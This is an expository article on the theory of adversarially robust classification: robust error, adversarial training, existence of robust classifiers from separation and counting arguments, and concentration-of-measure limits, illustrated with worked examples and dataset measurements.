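# Adversarially robust classification as a learning problem of its own

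## What robust classification asks for

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. In machine learning, a classifier is trained on labelled examples and then tested on new examples from the same source. Adversarially robust classification also requires the classifier to correctly label every input within a fixed distance of each new example. The word "adversarial" refers to an imagined opponent who knows the classifier and makes whatever small change to an ordinary input does the most damage. This opponent acts only after training. Tampering with the training data is a separate subject, known as poisoning.

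Researchers had described attacks of this kind on spam filters by 2004, but the problem became prominent in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks mislabel images after changes too small for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that moving each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record could change the label given by GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier. The weakness has persisted, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the evidence for it as overwhelming in models ranging from linear classifiers to deep networks.

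### Standard error and robust error

Suppose each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and the label y is +1 or −1, and suppose an unknown probability distribution D generates the pairs. The standard error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

P[ h(x) ≠ y ].

The robust error replaces the single point x with a whole set of points U(x), the perturbation set, which contains every input the opponent may substitute for x:

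P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

An example counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one point in U(x). Usually U(x) is a ball, the set of all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius. When ε = 0, the robust error equals the standard error. As ε grows, the robust error can rise but never fall, and the definition allows a classifier with a standard error of 1% to have a robust error of 100%.

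The formula concerns whether a bad point exists, which Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish from whether anyone could find it. Running an attack on a test set therefore gives only a lower bound on robust error, because a stronger attack might find bad points that the first one missed. An upper bound requires a proof that the label stays constant throughout the ball.

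The norm matters as much as the radius. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the opponent alter every pixel a little. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance. For strings of bits, the usual measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ. In a grey image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1, and so does turning a single pixel from black to white. Neither norm captures human perception perfectly, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but each makes the requirement exact. Some of the theory needs no norm and allows U(x) to be any non-empty set the learner knows in advance.

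### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of the worst perturbation by hand. A linear classifier with weight vector w computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and outputs its sign. It classifies (x, y) correctly when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive.

Now let the opponent change each coordinate by at most ε. To push the score the wrong way, the best move at coordinate i is to shift x_i by the full ε, in the direction that the sign of w_i makes harmful. That costs ε|w_i|. The coordinates do not interfere with one another, so the total loss is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁. The classifier is therefore robust at (x, y) exactly when

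y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁.

Suppose there are 1,000 weights, all equal to 1, and a correctly classified input has a score of 20. Then ‖w‖₁ = 1,000, and the opponent can change the predicted label by moving every coordinate in the direction that lowers the score, as long as each moves by more than 20/1,000 = 0.02. If each coordinate instead moved up or down by 0.02 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by only about 0.6.

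The same calculation works for other norms. Under ℓ2 perturbations the loss is ε‖w‖₂, or about 31.6ε here, so the input is safe up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.63. In general, when perturbations are measured in the ℓp norm, the loss is ε times the dual norm ℓq of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Real data behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The perturbation is visible, but people can still read the digits.

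They also argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions near any given input. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the path from an input to its adversarial version and found that the two lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along that path than in a random direction. So the linear case proves that small changes can add up to a wrong label, but it doesn't settle how they do so in a deep network.

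### Which label is right after the change

The definition above kept the original label y for every point in the ball. That is a choice. Suppose there is a true labelling function c, the target. Two conventions are in use:

- constant-in-the-ball: z is an error if h(z) ≠ c(x), so the right answer stays what it was before the change;
- exact-in-the-ball: z is an error if h(z) ≠ c(z), so the right answer is whatever the target gives at the new point.

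The conventions agree when no perturbation within the radius changes the true label. That assumption is sensible for imperceptible changes to photographs but fails badly elsewhere. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give the example of a parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd. Flipping any chosen bit flips the true label, so the true function has robust error 1 under the constant-in-the-ball convention if an opponent may change one bit, whereas under the exact-in-the-ball convention the true function has robust error 0 at any radius.

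The conventions can also disagree in the other direction. Diochnos and colleagues studied conjunctions, functions that output 1 only when all of their chosen bits are 1, on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the target uses 5 bits and a learner has chosen a conjunction of 50. To make the learned function output 1 where the right answer was 0, the opponent must turn on every missing bit among the 50, which takes about 25 flips for a typical input. Under the exact-in-the-ball convention, the opponent only needs to turn on the target's 5 bits, which makes the true answer 1 while the learned function still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that this takes at most 6 flips on average, so the same classifier looks less robust under this convention.

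Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball convention because, in their view, an opponent should succeed only by making the classifier disagree with the truth. But checking this requires true labels at points nobody has labelled. The constant-in-the-ball convention needs only the label that came with the example, and it still makes sense when no target function exists, as when two people would label the same picture differently. Most of the learning theory uses it, and "robust error" without qualification refers to it. Some papers use both. For example, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, introduce the problem with the exact-in-the-ball formula and then prove their theorems with a fixed label.

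A third convention compares h(z) with the classifier's own output h(x) and ignores the true label, so a classifier that gives every input the same label counts as perfectly robust. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that mixing up these definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, no class of functions on bit strings is robustly learnable from a reasonable number of examples under every distribution, even when the adversary can flip only one bit. In the same year, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable, against any perturbation set. The first theorem uses the exact-in-the-ball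 convention and the second uses the constant-in-the-ball convention.

A small example shows how both theorems can hold. The target copies either the first bit of the input or the second, and in the data those two bits always agree, so the learner cannot tell from any sample, however large, which bit the target copies. Once the opponent flips one of the bits, the two candidate targets disagree, and any answer the learner gives is wrong for one of them. This illustrates the first theorem. Under the constant-in-the-ball convention, both candidates already have robust error 1, since flipping the bit that a function copies changes its output. The second theorem requires only that the learner do about as well as the best function in the class, which any learner does here because even the best function has robust error 1.

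### The largest radius one could ask for

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) set an upper limit on how much robustness it is reasonable to demand. They consider two distributions, one for each label, and call a classifier maximally robust if, for each label, it has at least a 0.99 probability of being right on the entire ball around a random example. The ball's radius is proportional to the diameter of the data, which is the greatest distance between any two possible inputs of the same class.

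Two strings of d bits are at most √d apart in Euclidean distance, so a maximally robust classifier withstands perturbations of length κ√d for some constant κ that does not shrink as d grows. Such a perturbation can flip a fixed fraction of the bits. No classifier can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because at radius √d/2 the balls around two strings with different labels both contain their midpoint, which cannot have both labels. These perturbations are far larger than imperceptible changes to a photograph. Maximally robust classifiers can still be shown to exist for some tasks by comparing volumes, which makes the later hardness theorems striking.

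*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses "maximally robust" in another sense, for the linear classifier whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. This property is specific to one training set, and the distance may be very small.

### Learning a classifier from examples

Even when a good classifier exists, it may not be possible to find it from data. The standard framework for studying this problem is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner is given m independent examples from D and a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all linear ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a classifier whose error is at most α above that of the best classifier in H. "Probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to α. The guarantee must hold for every distribution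 D, and the smallest m that achieves it is the sample complexity. Robust PAC learning uses the same definition with robust error instead of standard error.

In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has zero robust error, and the learner must achieve robust error below α. In the agnostic setting, no such classifier is guaranteed to exist, so the learner only has to come within α of the lowest robust error in H.

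The richness of the class determines the sample complexity in ordinary learning. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V measures this richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules on a line of the form "positive if x is above some threshold" can give a single point either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two points positive and the larger negative, so V = 1. Linear classifiers with 1,000 weights, as in the example above, have V = 1,000. An ordinary PAC learner exists exactly when V is finite, and in the realizable setting the best learners need on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/α examples.

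For years, it was an open question whether robust learning needs more examples than standard learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and, a few weeks later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) showed that, with the right type of learner, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more.

The proviso concerns what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of H. An improper learner may return any function at all. If H contains the linear classifiers, a majority vote among three of them is usually not linear, so a learner that outputs such votes is improper. In ordinary learning one can mostly ignore the difference, because the obvious proper method works: choose the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Its robust counterpart is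 robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, which picks the h in H that minimises

(1/m) · (number of training examples (x, y) for which some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y).

RERM is the natural first idea. It is a proper learner, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that every proper learner can fail, even when V = 1.

RERM is also hard to carry out. Merely evaluating the count means deciding, for each training example, whether a bad point exists somewhere in an infinite ball. The formula with ‖w‖₁ settles this for a linear classifier. For a neural network no comparable formula exists, and practitioners use an approximation called adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. Write θ for the network's weights and L for a loss, a smooth penalty that grows as the network's output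 moves away from the right label. The aim is to choose θ to minimise the average, over examples, of

max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y).

The inner maximum is the opponent's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For ℓ∞ perturbations, training goes as follows:

1. Start from a training input, or from a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each coordinate, and move every coordinate a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
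3. If the result has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, then adjust the weights θ to lower the loss at the point reached.

The attack in this loop is projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained with a single large step instead. Their network's error on inputs altered by that one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of low robust error, since a better attack could cause more errors.

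Adversarial training falls short of RERM because it minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes, and because neither the inner nor the outer problem has a shape that guarantees finding the optimum. Mądry and colleagues found reassuring evidence on the inner problem. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledged that much worse points might still exist in isolated places that gradients do not lead to. Even a perfect solution would fit only the training examples, and Montasser notes that adversarially trained models often have low robust error on those and high robust error on new ones. Theorems about RERM can therefore guide adversarial training, but they do not automatically apply to it.

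### Five explanations for the lack of robust classifiers

Trained classifiers could lack robustness for quite different reasons. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four, and their follow-up paper with Yin Tat Lee added the one that stands second here:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but no efficient program computes one.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too many examples.
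4. A modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but finding it takes too much computation.
5. An efficient learning algorithm exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension d. The second explanation is possible because a classifier is a mathematical function, and a function can be well defined even if every program that computes it takes impractically long. A learner then has nothing usable to output, however much data and training time it gets. In the fourth explanation, a fast classifier exists, and the only difficulty is finding it.

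Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, call the five cases "possible worlds". Which case applies depends on the task, the norm and the radius. Increasing the radius alone can change the case, because any task falls under the first once the balls of opposite classes overlap almost everywhere. For photographs and imperceptible changes, the first case looks unlikely because people label such images correctly with few errors, as Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn observe. Human vision is also fast, which counts against the second case. It is much weaker evidence on the other three, since nobody knows how many examples, or how much computation over the course of evolution, went into developing it.

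Degwekar and colleagues also warn that calling polynomial-time algorithms "efficient" is only a rough guide to what a computer can do in practice. When d = 1,000, an algorithm that takes d¹⁰ steps counts as efficient but needs 10³⁰ steps, while one that takes 2^(d/100) steps counts as inefficient but needs only about a thousand.

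## Why robust classifiers can exist

For some tasks, elementary mathematics is enough to prove that a classifier can tolerate very large perturbations. One way is to count inputs, because if one class contains few enough of them, almost all other inputs are far from that class. Another is to measure the gap between the classes and put the decision boundary in the middle. Both arguments show that such a classifier exists, but neither gives a practical way to learn it.

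### Counting bit strings

Suppose the inputs are strings of d bits. One class is a list S of at most 2^(d/2) strings. The other class is random, so each of its examples is equally likely to be any of the 2^d possible strings. Bubeck and colleagues use this pair of classes, taking S from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, and remark that a volume argument gives a maximally robust classifier. They leave out the steps, which are short:

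1. Pick one string and a fraction t below 1/2. The number of strings within td flips of it is at most 2^(d·ent(t)), where ent(t) = t·log₂(1/t) + (1 − t)·log₂(1/(1 − t)) is the binary entropy of t.
2. S has at most 2^(d/2) members, so at most 2^(d/2 + d·ent(t)) strings lie within td flips of some member.
3. Divide by 2^d. The share of all strings that lie this close to S is at most 2^(−d(1/2 − ent(t))).

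The entropy bound in step 1 has a quick proof. If each bit of a string is 1 with probability t, every string with at most td ones has probability at least 2^(−d·ent(t)). These probabilities sum to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(d·ent(t)) such strings. The same bound applies to the number of strings that differ from any given string in at most td bits.

The share in step 3 shrinks exponentially with d as long as ent(t) is below 1/2, which holds for t up to about 0.11. So nearly all strings differ from every member of S in more than a tenth of their bits.

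When d = 1,000 and t = 0.1, S has at most 2^500 strings, and each has at most about 2^469 strings within 100 flips. Together these neighbourhoods contain at most about 2^969 strings, or 2^−31 of the cube, which is less than one string in two billion.

Now let the classifier answer "S" if the input is within 50 flips of some member of S, and "random" otherwise. If the opponent flips 50 bits of a member of S, the result is still within 50 flips of S, so the answer is right. A random string almost always starts more than 100 flips from S, and after 50 flips it is still more than 50 away. The classifier therefore tolerates 50 flips, with no errors on S and an error probability of at most 2^−31 on random strings.

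The Euclidean version needs a different threshold, because the opponent may also move a bit part of the way, to a value such as 0.5. Two strings that differ in 100 bits are √100 = 10 apart, and their midpoint is 5 from each, so the classifier should answer "S" for points within a distance of 5 of S. It then tolerates a radius of 5, while the diameter of the cube is √1,000, or about 31.6. The ratio of the radius to the diameter, about 0.16, stays the same as d grows, which makes the classifier maximally robust.

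The bound is useful only in high dimensions. With t = 0.1 and d = 100, it allows up to 12% of random strings to lie near S. The definition of maximal robustness permits 1%, and the bound falls below that once d passes about 215. A larger S also requires a smaller t. If S contains 2^(0.9d) strings, the counting argument works only for t below about 0.013.

### A function that may be impossible to compute

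The argument uses only the length of the list. Some lists make the classifier trivial to run. For example, let S be the 2^500 strings of 1,000 bits whose last 500 bits are all 0. The distance from an input to S is then the number of 1s in the input's second half, which a program can count quickly. For a random string, this distance is about 250.

For a list with no visible pattern, the obvious program compares the input with each of the 2^500 members, or about 3 × 10^150 comparisons, and there may be no faster method. If S comes from a pseudorandom generator, no efficient program can do much better than guessing, even without an opponent. A maximally robust classifier still exists, so the count rules out the first of the five explanations for this task but not the second.

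One of the classes here is small because robustness requires it. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved a partial converse for data inside a Euclidean ball of radius 1. If a classifier has robust error η at radius ε, then at least one class must have all but η of its probability inside a set of volume at most C·e^(−dε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a safe example must lie at least ε inside the region with its label, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. In 1,000 dimensions, removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 leaves about 10^−46 of its volume.

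Small volume is not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that each class have its own set and that examples of one class rarely fall within 2ε of another's set. They prove that under this condition a robust classifier exists, and that its robust error is at most the total probability of the exceptions. Like the count, their theorem does not provide a general algorithm.

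### Classes with a gap between them

The simplest case has no exceptions at all. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. For two classes, write X₊ and X₋ for the sets of possible positive and negative inputs, and define a score

f(x) = (dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)) / 2r,

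where dist(x, X₊) is the distance from x to the nearest positive input. The classifier outputs the sign of f(x), so it picks the nearer class.

A positive example has distance 0 to X₊ and at least 2r to X₋, so its score is at least 1. By the triangle inequality, moving the input changes each of these distances by at most the distance moved, so the score changes by at most the distance moved divided by r. Any move shorter than r therefore lowers the score by less than 1 and leaves it positive. The same argument holds for negative examples with the signs reversed. The classifier thus has zero standard error and zero robust error at every radius below r, so it is robust without losing accuracy. At exactly r there can be a tie, because the midpoint between a positive and a negative example 2r apart is equally close to both.

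For example, suppose the gap is 0.2, so r = 0.1, and the opponent moves a positive example by 0.06. The example is now at most 0.06 from the positive class and at least 0.14 from the negative class, so its score is at least 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

A function is locally Lipschitz at a point, with constant L, if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved within some radius of that point. Near the data, the score f has L = 1/r. This property links the construction to neural networks, which also compute a continuous score and then round it to a label. With more than two classes, Yang and colleagues compute the distance to each class, divide by r, and choose the class with the smallest result.

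The best place for the boundary depends on the norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies the decision axis, the set of points equally close to two classes. Its main example has two concentric spheres as the classes. If their radii are 1 and 2, in 1,000 dimensions, the best boundary for the ℓ2 norm is the sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 from both classes. The best boundary for the ℓ∞ norm comes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. A classifier that is as robust as possible in one norm can therefore be fragile in another.

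Separation is sufficient for a robust classifier, but it isn't necessary. The bit-string example has no gap, because a random string can happen to be a member of S. Pal and colleagues give a continuous example on the surface of a unit sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the other covers the rest of the surface evenly. The classes touch, but if the classifier puts its boundary at 0.1 and the opponent can move a point by 0.01, only the outermost tenth of the polar class can be pushed across it. In high dimensions almost none of the other class lies near the boundary, so the robust error is about 5% when the classes are equally common.

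### Gaps in image datasets

To check whether real images satisfy the condition, Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad categories). For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

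| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Half the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column gives the value of r for the theorem, and it exceeds the usual ε in every row. The ratio of r to ε is smallest for SVHN, at about 1.5.

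These figures leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues dropped three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, including a picture that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. From Restricted ImageNet they dropped two very noisy images and three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. With the duplicates included, the smallest gap would be zero. Such conflicts are also rare in other datasets. *OCCAM* (2024) reports none in CIFAR-10, 3 duplicates with different labels among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images, and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K. These conflicts make a perfect score impossible but would add very little to the robust error.

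Minimum distances are a crude summary, since a single close pair can determine them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had already given a formula for the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve with two classes. Two differently labelled examples conflict if their perturbation sets share a point. No classifier can label that point correctly for both, so it must make an error on at least one of them. In a sample with equally many examples of each class, the lowest robust error equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed, using each example at most once, divided by the total number of examples. Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to two classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, they found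 the classes "very well separated".

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends this to more than two classes. Three equally likely examples, each with a different label, can have perturbation sets that overlap in pairs but share no common point. A classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input can be robust on only one of the three. One that picks at random between the two plausible labels in each overlap gets every example right half the time. On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible robust error is 0 at a Euclidean radius of 2. The best models with proven guarantees had error rates of 44% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

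Neural networks can also represent robust classifiers of these finite datasets. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary architectures on the test images as well as the training images. At the usual ε, the networks withstood attack on 99.98% of test images for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. Because these figures were measured with an attack, they are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that when classes are a positive distance apart, some network whose output never changes faster than its input classifies them without error. The result doesn't limit the number of parameters the network needs.

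Training on the test set can show that a robust classifier exists, but it shows little about learning one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a given number of examples is too few to learn one that is both accurate and robust. In these tasks, one small coordinate reveals the label, so a learner can be accurate by using that coordinate alone. The opponent can change it, so a robust classifier must instead use the large coordinates, through a rule that the examples do not determine.

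### From separated samples to a separated distribution

The theorem concerns every input the distribution could produce, but the measurements cover only tens of thousands of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that any close images with different labels must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets apart from the few noisy examples.

If none of 10,000 test images lies within 2ε of a differently labelled training image, then fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images do, at 95% confidence. But this bound covers only distances to one fixed training set. Two new images with different labels could still lie within 2ε of each other, and in high dimensions a sample can easily miss such pairs.

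Classes can be far apart in a sample even when no robust classifier exists. Suppose points are spread evenly over a cube with 1,000 coordinates between 0 and 1, and labelled by whether the first coordinate is above 0.5. In a sample of 60,000 points, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between the classes will almost certainly exceed 0.8, because two points nearly always differ widely in at least one coordinate. No classifier beats guessing at a radius of 0.25, even though the task looks safe up to 0.4 by the standard of the table. Each point in the lower half can be paired with the point whose first coordinate is 0.5 larger and whose other coordinates are the same. The two have different labels and their perturbation sets meet halfway, so every classifier fails on at least one of them. The pairs cover the whole cube, so the robust error is at least 50%.

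A control experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a similar effect occurs with photographs, even though they are far from uniform noise. They gave the images random labels and measured the gaps between classes again. The smallest gaps in CIFAR-10 fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, still well above 2ε = 0.062. In MNIST they were 0.231 and 0.290, also above its 2ε of 0.2. The separation theorem therefore guarantees a robust classifier for the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training set too. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label barely changed, at 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. Yang and colleagues correctly stress that the smallest gaps are larger with the real labels, but most of the separation between classes at this ε exists between photographs regardless of their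 class.

This also limits the classifiers one can build from the data. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, and *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that it is robust around the training examples up to half the smallest gap between classes. It may still mislabel a new photograph of a cat if the closest training example is a dog. The classifier in the separation theorem avoids this error only because its definition uses every possible cat and dog.

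There is direct evidence that some classes overlap. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 labels with groups of people's judgments and finds some test images that are hard for people to recognise and some that appear to be mislabelled. If a picture can reasonably receive either of two labels, the classes overlap there, and no classifier can separate them exactly over the whole distribution, even if one can in the sample. Perturbations add to the ambiguity. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified, and people misclassified many of them too. Human vision is therefore good evidence that robust classifiers exist for small perturbations, but weaker evidence that perfect ones exist at the radii used in benchmarks.

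Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the overlap between classes is large enough to matter. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest possible standard error when the same input sometimes carries different labels. In their analysis, requiring robustness amounts to blurring each class over the perturbation set, which can only increase the overlap. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.84% for the best result they cite from 2023.

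Zhang and Sun's 67.49% limit is hard to reconcile with the finding that the lowest robust error on the CIFAR-10 training set is zero. The results differ because the two methods make different assumptions about the space between images. If the gap between classes is wide enough, blurring creates no overlap and the limit disappears. Zhang and Sun estimate the distribution by kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a smooth bump of probability. With 50,000 training images in a space of 3,072 pixel values, the estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps and can produce overlap that no actual pair of images shows. Part of their analysis also uses a stricter definition, which counts a failure whenever a possible input inside the ball has a different true label. The 67.49% is therefore better read as an estimate under particular assumptions than as a proven limit.

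Measuring distances in existing datasets cannot settle whether robust classifiers can exist. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) considers conditions like those of Pal and colleagues, in which each class concentrates in a small region well away from the others, and concludes that checking whether the distribution of natural images meets them is generally intractable.

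## When the data allow no robust classifier

For some distributions, every classifier with an ordinary error rate is fragile. The cause is concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces that puts almost every point close to any set that is not extremely small. So unless the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form an extremely small set, almost every example lies close to one of them.

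### How fast a small set grows

A disc gains the least area of any plane shape of the same size when a border of fixed width is added. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the Gaussian version of this fact, in which half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) take the place of discs.

Suppose each of d coordinates independently follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such coordinate is below t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set has probability Φ(a), the points within a Euclidean distance ε of it have probability at least

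Φ(a + ε),

with equality for half-spaces. The dimension does not appear in the formula.

Suppose one class is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a classifier mislabels 1% of it. Since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, at least half the class lies within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% within 4.65. A typical example has a length of √3,072, or about 55. If the opponent spreads a perturbation of length 2.33 evenly across the coordinates, each changes by only about 4% of its standard deviation.

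Reducing the error rate only slowly increases the distance from typical points to the nearest error. For half the points in the class to be more than a distance of 5 from every error, the error rate must be below about 3 in 10 million. For a distance of 10, it must be below 1 in 10^23.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the same formula holds for ℓ∞ perturbations of a standard Gaussian, but there it is a much weaker threat. If all the errors lie where the first coordinate is below −2.33, an opponent starting from the middle of the class must move that coordinate by 2.33 standard deviations, and being able to move the other 3,071 coordinates doesn't help.

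### Classifiers that make some errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to many other distributions. They use the exact-in-the-ball convention and assume only that the classifier has some standard error. Suppose that any set with at least half the probability grows to more than 99% when we add all points within a distance b. Then a classifier with 1% error is fragile, for two reasons:

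1. More than half of all examples lie within b of an error. Otherwise at least half would be farther away than that, and the points within b of this half would fill more than 99% of the space without including a single error. That leaves less than 1% for the errors.
2. The examples within b of an error are therefore a set with more than half the probability, so adding another b reaches more than 99% of examples.

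The theorem covers Gaussians, spheres, cubes and any distribution with independent coordinates under Hamming distance. For random strings of d bits, we can get a figure from McDiarmid's inequality, which Mahloujifar and colleagues also state. Let f(x) be the number of flips between x and the nearest error, and let A be its average. Flipping one bit changes f by at most 1, and for such functions the probability of falling to A − b or lower is at most e^(−2b²/d). But f is 0 on the errors themselves, which have probability 0.01. Setting b = A gives 0.01 ≤ e^(−2A²/d), so

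A ≤ √(d · ln(100) / 2).

When d = 1,000, the nearest error is on average at most about 48 flips away. This limit grows as √d, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the string as d increases.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple case in which two classes are spread evenly over concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They proved that in d dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where p is the accuracy on that sphere. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart.

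They then trained a network on 50 million examples. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of about 0.23, so the network was not far from the limit.

Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that this task nevertheless has an easy robust classifier, which compares the length of the input with 1.15, the midpoint between the two radii. It makes no errors and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another solution, which links every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. This links nearly all the points on the inner sphere to one another, while those on the outer sphere are too far apart to link.

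Training can even find a classifier that makes no errors on this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that squares its hidden values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. With 50 million examples, it learned a boundary that lies entirely between the spheres. With one million, the boundary crossed a sphere along most of the 500 axes, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the boundary's distortions average out on a random input. Their theorem is correct, but it limits only classifiers that make errors, and a classifier for this task need not make any.

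### Limits that apply to perfect classifiers

Two other theorems do not need any standard error. They make stronger assumptions about the data instead.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces the images from k independent Gaussian numbers. The generator is smooth, meaning that the image changes by at most L times the change in those numbers. If a classifier gives no label to more than half the images, the share of images whose label an opponent can change within a distance ε is at least

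1 − √(π/2) · e^(−ε²/2L²).

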